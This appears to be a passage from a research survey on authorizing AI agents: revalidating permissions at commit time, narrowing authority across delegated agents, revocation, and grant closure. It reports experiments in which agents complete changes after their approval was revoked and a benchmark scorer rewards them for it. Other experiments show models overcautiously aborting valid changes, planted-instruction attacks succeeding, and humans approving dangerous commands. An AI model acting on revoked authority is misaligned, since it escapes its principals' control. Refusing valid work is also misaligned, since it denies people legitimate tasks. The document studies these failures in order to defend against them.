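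Nobody had withdrawn the first approval, so a check for cancellations had nothing to find. Zhang and colleagues therefore state two separate rules. Once someone revokes a permission, the software must refuse any later attempt to use it. Once the target has moved past the revision the permission was based on, the software must also refuse, even if the permission is still live. With κ for the file's revision number, the second rule requires

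κ_grant = κ_now

at the moment of the write, and the comparison and the write must again be one step.

The live demonstration produced one overwrite in eight planned runs. Of the other seven, three never produced a pending change and four did not release an outdated approval. The larger controlled tests included 160 cases where another session had saved a newer version. The original rule overwrote the newer version every time, while the revision check prevented every overwrite. The revision check also applied all 140 writes whose approvals were current.

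*CONTINUITY* (2026) describes a related design with the opposite weakness from reservations. It carries security information through all the controls an agent's action passes. According to Santos-Grueiro's tests, its software rechecks for revocation at the last step, so it stops an action that a reservation would let through. But it let a permission given at version 7 change a ticket at version 8. A company might want to check for both revocation and version changes.

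Zhang and colleagues use "consumer-time validity" for the requirement that whatever a component relies on, whether data or permission, must still be valid when the component uses it. In one of their experiments, a server that runs language models for several customers kept processed text in memory for reuse. One customer's load failed halfway, but the server's index still listed the missing part as present. The next customer's request used that part, and in 10 out of 10 runs the model produced a correctly formatted tool call naming the wrong customer. The researchers recorded the calls but did not execute them. An execution boundary that takes the customer's identity from the login instead of the model's text would have caught the error.

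### Facts missing from the check

Commit-time authorization, like an envelope, cannot catch a change in a fact that its policy omits.

BSC-R ties each permission to the exact action and a chosen set of facts, then compares them again when the action commits. In Shu's test on 10,302 proposed actions with simulated changes, it blocked all 4,403 that had become invalid and allowed all 5,899 that were still valid. Shu then tried it on the test suite written for *CONTINUITY*, which covers more kinds of failure, and 25% of 2,560 attacks produced an invalid effect. Most of the failures involved facts that BSC-R did not track, such as where a piece of data had come from.

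*CONTINUITY* let none through, as one might expect on its own suite. Shu's reimplementation of another design, CommitGuard, let 44.5% through. Santos-Grueiro objects that this version used a different policy and boundary service from the commit-time study, so the figure is weak evidence about commit-time authorization itself.

The check also does not test whether the original permission was wise. In another of Shu's experiments, attackers planted instructions in material the agent read. They succeeded in 1.6% of runs with or without the boundary check, because the check detected only changes made after the system had accepted an action. A stricter policy reduced the attackers' success rate to 0.1%, but the share of tasks the agents completed fell from 81% to 69%.

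### Refusing valid actions

Software that tracks too much can also refuse valid actions. An early version of BSC-R did this because it compared the internal identifier of each authorization record. When another component recreated an equivalent record under a new identifier, BSC-R treated this as a change of authority. Shu replaced the identifier with the facts that determine authority, such as the person, the scope of the delegation and the policy.

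Santos-Grueiro found the same with version numbers. A version counter for the whole service made the software refuse all nine harmless test cases, including one where someone had replaced the approval for an unrelated action. With claims limited to the facts behind each effect, the software allowed all nine.

Requiring an action to match the user's approval exactly also prevents agents from completing some legitimate tasks. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) tested a strict mode with this requirement, and agents' completion rate for legitimate tasks fell by 35.4 to 43.8 percentage points. In a separate comparison, a looser mode produced 9 or 10 more completed tasks than exact matching, with no unsafe effects in 864 runs. For ordinary office work, a well-chosen range of permitted values seems better than an exact match, but a bank account number needs an exact match because any error makes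 it wrong.

### Outages and lost replies

If the approval service goes down, the safe response is to issue no new reservations, which also stops legitimate work. Anyone able to take the service offline could then halt every action that depends on it. Santos-Grueiro did not test such outages or recovery across several services.

A lost reply is harder to handle than an unavailable service. Suppose the company tells its bank to pay a supplier and the connection fails before the bank answers. The bank may have paid, or it may never have received the instruction. Retrying could pay the supplier twice, and giving up could leave the invoice unpaid.

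In Tong and colleagues' design, the software counts the original permission as used but its outcome as uncertain until the outcome is known. It may issue a replacement only once the provider confirms that the first request had no effect and guarantees to reject it if it arrives late. Without that guarantee, the software neither retries nor replaces the request. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) addresses the simpler problem of an agent requesting the same approved action again. Its software keeps a permanent record of each approval and returns the existing record instead of issuing new authority.

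Some providers can permanently close a request before a replacement is sent. Tong and colleagues tested this with external services, including the payment company Stripe. They ran 40 sequences in which the provider closed the first request before a replacement was sent, 30 races between confirming and cancelling a payment, and 10 crash recoveries. None produced a duplicate effect. The Stripe tests used Stripe's test mode, and a provider that cannot permanently close a request could not offer the same protection.

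When a request goes to an outside provider, the last authority check happens when the company's software records the request for sending, unless the company and the provider share one transaction. Revoking authority before that point blocks the request, but revoking it later does not cancel the request. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) describes the same limit. After a late revocation, the company has to find out what happened to the request instead of assuming that it stopped.

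### Information that has already left

A disclosure cannot be undone, unlike some mistaken payments. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that revoking access does not recall information a recipient already has. If an agent emails a contract to a supplier and the legal department withdraws permission a minute later, the supplier still has the contract.

The agent may also disclose information well before the step that the company regards as the action. For example, it might send a supplier's name and account number to an outside verification service while preparing a payment. A check on the transfer comes too late to prevent that disclosure. Each request that carries protected information out of the company is itself an effect, so it needs its own check before it is sent.

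## Passing authority to other agents and taking it back

Checking an action at commit time covers one agent at a time, but agents often hand parts of a task to other agents. Suppose a purchasing agent asks a second agent to review a supplier's contract and a third to order a printer. The company needs to know what each agent may do, how much they can spend in total, and whether they will all stop when it cancels the task.

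Attenuation is the rule that an agent may pass on no more authority than it holds. If the purchasing agent may read contracts, it can let the reviewer read one of them, but it can't let the reviewer edit payroll records, because it has no access to payroll.

### The confused deputy

Attenuation limits what the sender passes on, but the receiving agent may already have wider authority and use it for whoever asks. Norm Hardy described this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using the example of a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

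The user had no right to change the billing file. The compiler had permission to change it but no reason of its own to do so, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission, not whose request it was carrying out. With capabilities of the kind Dennis and Van Horn designed, the user would have had to give the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of its name, and the user had no ticket for the billing file.

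Agents can easily become confused deputies because they take requests in ordinary language. Suppose a reporting agent may read only the sales ledger, while a database agent may read both it and payroll. The reporting agent asks the database agent for staff costs listed by name. If the database agent relies on its own permission, the reporting agent receives payroll data it is not allowed to read. To prevent this, the database agent should use only the authority that both agents have.

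### How an envelope narrows down a chain

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, turns this rule into a calculation. Software outside the agents signs an envelope when a session starts. At each handover, it works out the recipient's envelope from the sender's envelope and the recipient's role, then signs the result. The scope of an envelope has four parts: resources R, types of action A, classes of data D and prohibited combinations of actions X. Two scopes combine as follows:

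S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The recipient gets only the resources, actions and data classes that appear in both scopes, but it gets the prohibitions from either one. For the contract review, the calculation might look like this:

| Part | Purchasing agent's envelope | Reviewer's role | Reviewer's envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Contracts, supplier records, orders | Contracts, legal templates | Contracts |
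| Actions | Read, write, pay, send outside | Read, send outside, delete | Read, send outside |
| Data | Public, internal, confidential | Public, internal | Public, internal |
| Prohibited together | Write and pay | Read and send outside | Both pairs |

Under the last row, the reviewer can read files or send messages outside the company, but not both. The software keeps one history of actions for the whole session, so two agents can't evade the prohibition by having one read and the other send. They can still evade it across two sessions, because each session starts a new history. The principal's declared purpose can also lift the prohibition on a particular pair of actions, but only before the session starts.

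Each envelope also has budgets, including limits on the length of the chain, the number of irreversible effects and the "blast radius", a measure of possible damage. Muruaga's software gives each resource a damage score between 0 and 1. By default, an agent's blast-radius limit is 70% of the limit of the agent above it. If the first agent's limit is 1, the second agent's is 0.7 and the third's is 0.49. In Muruaga's illustrative scores, a shared team document scores 0.40 and a customer record 0.72, so the third agent could use the document but not the record. Using the document would leave it with 0.09, too little for a calendar entry, which scores 0.14.

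What an agent has already used also counts against any new agent it starts, so it can't restore a spent budget by starting a helper. Muruaga proves from these rules that the set of resources an agent can reach never grows from one agent to the next in a chain. An attacker who takes over the third agent can therefore reach no more than that agent could.

The direct evidence for delegation is 99 scripted scenarios with chains of two to eight handovers, all of which gave the expected decision. In a larger test, Muruaga inserted a malicious call into benchmark runs, as though an attacker fully controlled the model. Without the software, 75% to 100% of attempts to send data out succeeded, depending on the setting, and none succeeded with it. That result depends heavily on the list of prohibited pairs. When Muruaga removed one pair in a separate benchmark, 39.9% of the data-stealing attempts succeeded.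 The software also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by 8.6 percentage points with simulated human approvals and 13.9 without them.

*Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)* (Michalak, 2026) also proposes signed envelopes that may only narrow, with a signed receipt at each handover. Like Das's document, it is an individual's Internet-Draft, not a standard. It was last revised in April 2026 and expired without adoption.

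### Two agents that each buy one item

Narrowing each agent's envelope doesn't limit what several agents do together. Suppose a company lets its purchasing agent buy one printer. The agent starts two helpers to search different shops and lets each buy at most one printer. Neither helper has more authority than the purchasing agent, so both handovers satisfy attenuation. But if both helpers find a good price, the company gets two printers, one more than it authorized.

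Write q for the number of printers the purchasing agent may buy, and q₁ and q₂ for the numbers its helpers may buy. Attenuation requires

q₁ ≤ q and q₂ ≤ q

but the company wanted

q₁ + q₂ ≤ q

With one printer allowed in each envelope, the first condition holds but the second fails, because the two envelopes together allow two printers. Ten helpers could buy ten. Muruaga's proof compares each agent only with the one above it, so it does not by itself rule this out. Signatures don't prevent it either, because the envelopes are all genuine.

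To enforce a total, the helpers need a shared counter. Schrock (2026), in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*, describes a store that keeps one for each grant:

remaining = total − consumed − reserved

As in Tripathi and colleagues' budget checks, each helper has to reserve what it needs before acting. The first helper reserves the printer, so the store refuses the second helper. The store releases a reservation only if the helper can prove that it never placed the order, and otherwise counts the printer as bought.

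This works only if all the helpers use the same store. Suppose offices in London and Singapore keep separate stores and exchange totals every minute. Each could see that one printer remains and buy one before the next exchange. Schrock requires a company in this position to name a single system that may use the grant, or to disclose that the limit applies to each system separately. Schrock doesn't claim that the draft prevents double spending between organisations or by offline systems.

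### Budgets that agents transfer

A company may also want to give each helper its own share of the money. In Schrock's design, the budget for a helper has to leave the parent's account. Suppose a purchasing agent has $2,500 and allocates $1,000 to helper A and $800 to helper B:

| Agent | If the software copies the budget | If the software transfers shares |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | $2,500 | $700 |
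| Helper A | $2,500 | $1,000 |
| Helper B | $2,500 | $800 |
| Most they can spend together | $7,500 | $2,500 |

The store debits the parent before it activates the helper's grant, and the debit record identifies that grant, so one debit can't fund two helpers. If the system fails between these two steps, the money stays debited until somebody resolves the failure. This may delay a purchase, but it can't create extra money.

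Transfers require the parent to guess how much each helper will need. If A needs $1,200 and B only $300, A will run out while B has money to spare. A single shared counter avoids this but lets one faulty helper spend the whole budget. Transfers seem better when the company trusts some helpers less than others.

Schrock also points out that checking each handover may not be enough to check the whole chain. For example, a careless rule might treat a new spending limit as "no broader" if it is at most 5% higher than the old one. Under that rule, an agent with a $100 limit could pass on a $105 limit, and the recipient could pass on $110, which is 10% above the original. The draft requires software to refuse a longer chain unless it can show that the comparisons combine safely.

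Like AgentROA, this draft is an individual's proposal and not a standard. Schrock last updated it on 9 September 2026. It is still active as version 06, and its intended status is "experimental". Schrock works for EMILIA Protocol, a company whose authorization receipts the draft can use.

### Expiry and limits on use

The simplest way to end authority is to set an expiry time. If nobody checks for revocation in the meantime, an agent can keep using a token until it expires. At 10 calls a second, a token that lasts 300 seconds allows up to

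10 × 300 = 3,000

calls after revocation. That is the worst case, where the company revokes the permission immediately after issuing the token. If revocation is equally likely at any point in the token's life, the average is 1,500.

A limit of 50 uses allows at most 50 calls after revocation. When the agent has used them up, it has to ask for a new permission, and the authority service refuses. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, compares the two limits in general. Let v be the agent's speed, T the token's lifetime and n the number of permitted uses. The largest possible numbers of calls after revocation are

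D_expiry = v × T

D_uses = n

The second doesn't depend on speed, so it stays at 50 even if the agent makes 1,000 calls a second. At that rate, the 300-second token would allow 300,000 calls.

This comparison favours use limits partly because they force the agent to renew more often. At 10 calls a second, an agent makes 50 calls in 5 seconds. A token that expired after 5 seconds would also allow at most 50 calls and would need renewing just as often. The use limit does better only if the agent speeds up. It can do worse for a slow agent, because one that acts once a day could keep a 50-use permission for 50 days. A grant with both an expiry time and a use limit covers fast and slow agents.

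A use limit also applies to each grant separately, so an agent with 20 grants of 50 uses each could make 1,000 calls. Even 50 calls can do a lot of harm, since 50 payments of $50,000 total $2.5 million. Parakhin acknowledges that an attacker could choose the most damaging calls within the limit.

### Where the 120-fold reduction comes from

In *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Tallam (2026) cites Parakhin's 120-fold reduction in unauthorized operations as evidence that time-based revocation is wrong for autonomous agents. The figure comes from one of Parakhin's three simulations, and Tallam doesn't give the settings used.

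That simulation has a single agent updating customer records at a constant 100 operations per tick, the simulation's unit of time. Parakhin revokes its permission at tick 0, the worst possible moment. The agent's token lasts 60 ticks, and the alternative is a limit of 50 uses:

(100 × 60) ÷ 50 = 6,000 ÷ 50 = 120

The ratio therefore follows from the chosen settings. With a 30-tick token it would be 60, and with a limit of 500 uses it would be 12. The ten repeat runs gave identical results because nothing in this scenario is random. Sending the agent a revocation message instead allowed 500 operations, because the message took 5 ticks to arrive.

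Parakhin's banking simulation gave a different result. It had ten agents, three levels of delegation and agents that acted only about half the time:

| Method | Average operations after revocation |
|---|---|
| Revocation message | 14.9 |
| Expiry | 29.9 |
| Limit of 60 uses | 32.3 |
| Periodic check | 35.3 |

Here the use limit did slightly worse than expiry, partly because the 120-tick token had only 20 ticks left when the revocation came. Parakhin also reports a 184-fold reduction in a third simulation, but that simulation ran for only 300 ticks and the token was set to last 3,000, so it never expired.

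The simulations support Parakhin's point that a fast agent can do a lot before a token expires. They don't show that use limits would reduce unauthorized actions 120-fold in a real company. (Parakhin works for Okta, which sells identity and access software.)

### Revoking one agent or a whole chain

Revocation lets the company end authority as soon as it learns of a problem, provided that the revocation reaches the software carrying out the action. The company also has to decide what happens to agents further down the chain. Schrock's draft requires each grant to state in advance which of two rules applies. A direct revocation stops the named agent but leaves in place any authority that agent has already transferred. A cascade also stops every agent below it.

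If the company is replacing a purchasing agent that works correctly, it may want the helpers to finish, so a direct revocation makes sense. If an attacker has taken over the purchasing agent, the attacker may have instructed the helpers as well, so a cascade is safer. Because the choice is part of the signed grant, neither the agent nor its helpers can change it later.

The store checks for revocation again immediately before an operation goes to an outside service. This check also covers revocation of any agent higher in the chain whose grant is marked "cascade". An operation that has reserved part of a budget must still pass it. By contrast, the receiving service could still accept Santos-Grueiro's short-lived reservations after someone had withdrawn the approval.

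Schrock also describes an emergency freeze, which stops the store from admitting new operations in a whole area of the business. Waiting reservations become invalid and stay invalid after the freeze ends. A company could let an automatic fraud detector start a freeze, but the detector's grant must not also let it end one.

### A grant that closes when the tests pass

Authority can become unnecessary even when nobody has discovered a problem. For example, a coding agent may need a file for only ten minutes of a two-hour task. Santos-Grueiro's PORTICO monitor withdraws temporary access when the subtask that justified it ends, a process called closure.

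In the timeout task described earlier, the full sequence runs as follows:

| Step | What happens | PORTICO's response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The task starts | Gives access to src/api.py, its test file and the test command |
| 1 | The agent tries to read the packaging note | Refuses |
| 2 | The agent requests src/serialization.py | Finds a matching rule and issues handles |
| 3 | The agent reads and edits the file | Permits both through the handles |
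| 4 | The tests pass | Closes the grant and removes the handles |
| 5 | The agent tries to use an old handle | Refuses because the grant has closed |
| 6 | The agent tries the packaging note again | Refuses |

A handle is a reference to one resource and one kind of access, valid only while its grant is open. After step 4, the agent still has the file's name and contents in memory, but it can no longer open or change the file. To use the file again, it needs a new grant, which requires a new event such as human approval or the start of another phase.

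The agent can't keep a grant open or close one by announcing what stage it has reached. PORTICO launches the tests itself and reads the result, and it also accepts notices from the software managing the task and from authenticated people.

### PORTICO's results

To isolate the effect of closure, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that never took grants back. Both started with the same access and issued the same grants at the same points. In 10 runs each, they completed every task and made the same decisions until PORTICO closed the grant. The agent then tried to read the temporary file again. PORTICO refused all 10 attempts, and the other version allowed all 10.

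Santos-Grueiro also tested writes and other effects through old handles:

| Test | PORTICO | Version without revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed scripts writing to files | 0 of 6 took effect | 6 of 6 took effect |
| Scripted agent changing files, changing version-control data or sending data out | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B told to produce the same kinds of effect | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

These are small, controlled tests. The fixed scripts used no model, and in the last test the researcher set up the handle and told the model to reuse it after closure. Repeated runs check reproducibility but are not independent samples. The experiments are good evidence that closure removes access that would otherwise remain, but they do not show how often agents would misuse that access.

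Removing a closed grant from the agent's list of options did not clearly reduce the number of forbidden requests. In one comparison, PORTICO blocked 67 requests, and a version that kept showing the agent every option blocked 84. In a smaller comparison, however, PORTICO blocked 48 and the other version blocked 39. Neither version let a forbidden effect through, so the check before execution mattered more than what the agent could see.

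Closure also made some legitimate work fail. Across 42 task-model combinations on real Python projects, agents completed 31 with PORTICO and all 42 when grants stayed open. Santos-Grueiro attributes the difference to contracts that closed access too early, contracts with no way to reopen it, and agents that did not request a new grant. For most coding files, this loss probably outweighs the risk of leaving access open a little longer. The case for closure is stronger for production systems, where one mistaken write can affect customers.

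In a separate comparison of three tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 completed all three with or without closure, while Gemini 3.5 Flash completed one either way. This suggests that closure doesn't necessarily stop capable agents from finishing tasks, but three tasks are too few to estimate how much it affects completion rates.

PORTICO handled one request at a time in these experiments. If an agent makes several calls at once, PORTICO may permit one just before the grant closes, and that call may take effect just after. Santos-Grueiro says that a system with parallel calls must either check the handle again immediately before the effect or process the closure in sequence with the calls.

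### Work already queued or in progress

Closing a grant or revoking a token may not stop work that an agent has already sent elsewhere. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that a delegated agent can continue after the agent above it has changed its plan. Suppose a purchasing agent reserves a printer at a shop and puts the final order in a queue. The company then cancels the task, the agent's software confirms the cancellation, the login service revokes the agent's token, and the program exits. A worker on another computer can still take the order from the queue and buy the printer.

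All three confirmations were true, but none of them covered the queue. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (September 2026) calls the condition the company wanted "root-scoped quiescence", meaning that a particular original permission can no longer cause any new protected effect and that the company has accounted for whatever that permission caused during the shutdown. Other work may continue under other permissions.

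The paper's method has four steps:

1. A central record retires the permission and prevents agents from creating new authority under it.
2. Each service that can produce an effect sets up a fence, after which it refuses any action that depends on the retired permission.
3. Each service issues a receipt for every action it accepted before its fence was in place.
4. The software matches every handover between services with one outcome: accepted, refused or expired.

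A service can still accept an action in the short interval between the first two steps, before it has set up its fence. The receipts ensure that the company at least finds out about such actions. In Muro's example, a fence at the payment system would stop the $42,000 transfer if it was still in the queue. If the bank had already accepted the transfer, the company would know from the receipt to try to recover the money.

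The fourth step covers work moving from one service to another. A scheduling service may report that it has nothing left to send just after passing on an order, and the shop may report that it has nothing waiting just before the order arrives. Both reports are correct, but the order is still in transit. Matching each dispatch with an outcome shows that this order doesn't have one yet.

### Agents that work under more than one permission

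The worker that handles the queue may also serve the sales department under a separate permission. Shutting it down would stop legitimate sales work. But if it carried on, it might complete the cancelled purchase using the sales department's authority, which would be another case of the confused deputy.

The method therefore lets the worker continue a job only if the other permission independently covers exactly the same operation and effect. The software must also make a new authorization decision and record the switch. If the sales department's permission doesn't cover buying printers, the order stops when the purchasing agent's authority ends. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a related rule in the VERA system, where a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent chain of permission supports it.

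The final verdict can be "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate". If the software finds an order that could still go through, the verdict is "not quiescent". If a service doesn't respond or can't report what it has accepted, the verdict is "indeterminate", however long the company waits. Companies that depend on many outside services may often get this verdict, because the method needs each service to provide a fence or reliable evidence about its pending work.

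The tests used 17 scripted cases and no real outside providers, and all 17 gave the expected result. Two runs that only cancelled the task and one that retired the permission without setting up a fence still accepted a late effect. Two runs that retired the permission and set up a fence rejected it, as did tests with a restarted system and an outdated process. The results show why a company needs to stop work at the service that carries it out, but not how long this would take across real banks, shops and cloud services.

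## Whether agents and people notice that a permission has lapsed

Revalidation is based on the assumption that agents, and the staff who use them, may not notice when a permission has lapsed. If they reliably noticed, a company would need far fewer of these controls. Researchers have tested agents by changing their authority partway through a task. The evidence on people is less direct and comes mostly from how they respond to approval prompts.

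### What agents do after a permission changes

Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks, each of which ended in a lasting change on a test service. The instructions allowed the change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or altered something it depended on. Each task had two versions with different changes, so each model had 36 runs under each of three conditions. In the first, the agent received no signal. In the second, a factual notice arrived with the result of the agent's preparation step. In the third, the agent received no notice but could use a tool to check the current status at any time.

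Nothing outside the agent checked its authority in these runs. The table counts runs in which the agent completed the task by making a change it was no longer authorized to make. The last column shows how often agents with the status tool used it after the change.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Checked status after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
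| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

The "no signal" column makes the agents look more inattentive than they were, because in 22 of the 36 cases their tools could not have shown that the permission had lapsed. In the other 14, they could have found out by rereading a record. GPT-5.6 Sol made the unauthorized change in 8 of those 14, Sonnet in 9, Qwen in 11 and Gemma in 13. Fable did so in 6 of the 11 it answered.

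A notice nearly solved the problem for the three strongest models. It helped Qwen less, mainly because Qwen often sent the change together with the preparation step, before any notice could arrive. The status tool helped only agents that used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked it almost every time, but Sonnet, with the same tool and instructions, usually didn't.

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's API refused 107 of its 288 runs in the whole study under a cybersecurity rule that also blocks harmless work. The API refused every run of three tasks and none of six others, so the answered runs don't represent all tasks equally, and Fable's rates aren't strictly comparable with those of the other models.

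Agents can also be too cautious, so a low error rate on lapsed permissions means little without the error rate on valid ones. In a simpler experiment, Santos-Grueiro told the models whether a record was still valid and gave them only two options, committing the change or aborting. GPT-5.6 Sol committed 4 of 215 invalid changes, but it also aborted all 54 valid ones because it required a further check that the experiment didn't offer. Sonnet committed none of the invalid changes and 22 of the 54 valid ones. Qwen committed nearly every change.

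### Scores that reward revoked changes

An agent's developer may not notice the problem either. Santos-Grueiro took three tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, in which the agent changes an address, arranges a return or cancels an order. He added a permission that the customer could withdraw and revoked it just before the agent's first change. Gemma, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet each made the unauthorized change in all three tasks, and τ-bench's official scorer gave them full credit every time. Qwen made one such change and got credit for it too.

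The agents could not have noticed the revocation, since it came after they last checked. The scorer is at fault because it compares the final database with the expected one without checking permission. A developer who trained an agent on this score would reward it for carrying out revoked changes. When a status query revealed the revocation, every agent that received the answer did not make the change.

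The OpenHands coding tasks show the same thing with software releases. Without a check on the approval, 12 releases went out after their approval had been revoked. The code in all 12 had passed its tests, so a team looking only at test results would have seen 12 successes. In the 12 matching runs with the check, no agent ran the status command named in its instructions before first trying to publish, so only the check stopped those releases.

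### What an agent has to remember about permissions

Even when an agent learns of a revocation, it has to work out what the revocation affects. Suppose a company lets agent 1 export data, and agent 1 passes that permission to agent 2. If the company then revokes agent 1's permission, agent 2 must stop exporting data unless the company had also given it permission directly. Before the revocation, a list of who may export data would have looked the same whether or not agent 2 had that direct permission.

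Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, measure how much such a list leaves out. Take a chain in which the company authorizes agent 1, agent 1 authorizes agent 2, and so on down to agent N. Everyone in the chain has access. Now add any selection of extra grants that skip links, such as one from the company straight to agent 5. None of them changes who has access today, but each may decide who keeps it after a later revocation. There are

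m = N(N − 1) / 2

possible extra grants, and so 2^m different situations with the same list of current permissions. For ten agents, m is 45.

Storing 45 yes-or-no facts takes about six bytes, so the amount of memory is not the difficulty. The agent has to keep the right facts, and a summary that drops them puts a floor under its error rate. If each extra grant is equally likely to exist or not, and the agent retains b bits of information about them before learning which one will matter, then

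error rate ≥ h⁻¹(1 − b/m)

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), and h⁻¹ gives the value of p between 0 and ½. An agent that keeps half the information will be wrong at least 11% of the time on average, however good its reasoning.

Choi and colleagues tested models on pairs of cases like the one above. Both cases in a pair had the same current permissions and the same later revocation, but opposite correct answers. A model solved a pair only if it got both cases right. Four open-weight models that received a short summary of events solved 0, 0, 0 and 2 of 16 pairs. When a trusted service also reported whether the action was currently permitted, they solved 16, 16, 16 and 15. GPT-5.6 solved 30 of 32 pairs from the full history and none from summaries. The summaries were identical within each of those pairs, so the model could not use them to tell the two cases apart.

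In another test, two models had to keep their own notes as events arrived, using no more than 1,024 tokens. The complete record of current grants would always have fitted within that limit.

| What the model had when it answered | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A complete, correct record | 94 of 96 pairs | 88 of 96 pairs |
| The full history of events | 90 of 96 | 86 of 96 |
| Its own notes | 57 of 96 | 61 of 96 |

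Some notes were wrong or incomplete, but the model also misread notes that were good enough. In the cases about expiring permissions, Gemma's notes passed the researchers' checks for 30 of 32 pairs, but it answered only 15 of those 30 correctly. The prompts also described the full record as complete and the model's own notes as possibly incomplete, which may account for some of the difference between the two.

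In separate runs, Qwen attempted eight unauthorized actions when its permission check was only advisory and eight when software enforced the check. All eight took effect under the advisory check, and none did under the enforced one. Enforcement didn't improve Qwen's judgement, but it kept the bad judgement from doing harm, which is what the company needs when the action is a payment.

### Whether agents ask before acting

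An agent that is unsure whether a permission still holds can ask. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested when agents ask, using ten models and 156 short scenarios. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. Moving a thumbnail to the trash, where the user can recover it for 30 days, is reasonable, but deleting it permanently may deserve a question first. The model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse.

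Three computer science students labelled the scenarios, and their majority view served as the reference. The models erred in both directions:

| Model | Acted when the students would not have | Held back when the students would have acted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% |

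The students often disagreed with one another, so these are rough measures. Pochampally also turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks that the models had to carry out with tools, and every model asked less often than it had when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgements but asked in only 4.2% of the tasks. The cause is unclear because the two settings differed in several ways, including whether the model saw the proposed action written out. But a company can't assume an agent that gives careful answers about permission will pause at the same point when doing the work.

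The models did much better with written rules. Three of them scored between 97.3% and 100% when given policies that settled each case, and their only errors were asking unnecessary questions. This fits the service study, where a plain notice was enough for the stronger models. Agents seem to find it much easier to follow a clear rule about a fact in front of them than to decide on their own to look for such a fact.

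DelegationBench doesn't change permissions during a task, so it can't measure how often agents would ask again after one had lapsed. An agent that rarely asks for permission in the first place seems unlikely to ask more often after a lapse.

### What people approve

People are the other safeguard. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions in passing that users of the company's coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts. This figure is often quoted, but the source doesn't give the number of users or the period it covers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%.

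Neither figure proves carelessness, because a careful reader would approve 97% of the commands if 97% of them were safe. Anthropic therefore also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task without knowing what the study measured. At one point, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's classifier, a model that reviews commands in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

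The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though people who get through many prompts may also approve commands more readily from the start. The testers worked in a test environment and had less to lose than developers on their own projects. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most prompts with the classifier, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

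A lapsed permission is probably harder to spot than a dangerous command. The testers could have seen the danger by reading the prompt, but a finance manager who reads "pay $42,000 to this supplier" sees the same words before and after the fraud team opens its review, so the manager has no cue to check again.

### Standing approvals and incomplete prompts

Many users turn off permission prompts altogether. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules let any program written in a language such as Python run, which permits almost anything. About 62% of users had switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

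An agent with a standing rule doesn't ask for permission each time, so the rule's owner may not notice when the reason for it no longer applies. For example, a developer might allow a deployment command while building a prototype, and the rule would still be there when the project served customers. Anthropic's auto mode suspends the broadest rules but keeps narrower ones. The broad rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

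Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 21 agent products and found that 15 asked for approval while the agent worked. They argue that "always allow" choices and session-wide approvals keep widening what an agent may do, and found no product with a principled way of narrowing it. An expiry date on each permission would be a crude start. Deleting a permission when the project or role it was granted for changes would be better, if the software could detect the change.

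Sometimes the user could not have noticed the problem. Among the 17 security advisories that Santos-Grueiro reviewed, one concerned an installation prompt in the code editor Cursor that showed a command but hid its arguments, which determine what the command does. The agent product OpenClaw had a similar fault, and its "Allow Always" option turned approval of one exact command into approval of the same program with any arguments. In another Cursor case, approval of a tool server stayed in force after the command behind it had changed. Some of the vendors' fixes show the user more information, and others narrow the stored approval.

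### When a fresh question is worth asking

Every question costs the user some time and attention. Let p be the chance that a permission has lapsed, L the loss if the action goes ahead anyway, d the chance that the person notices, and c the cost of interrupting them. The question pays for itself if

p × d × L > c

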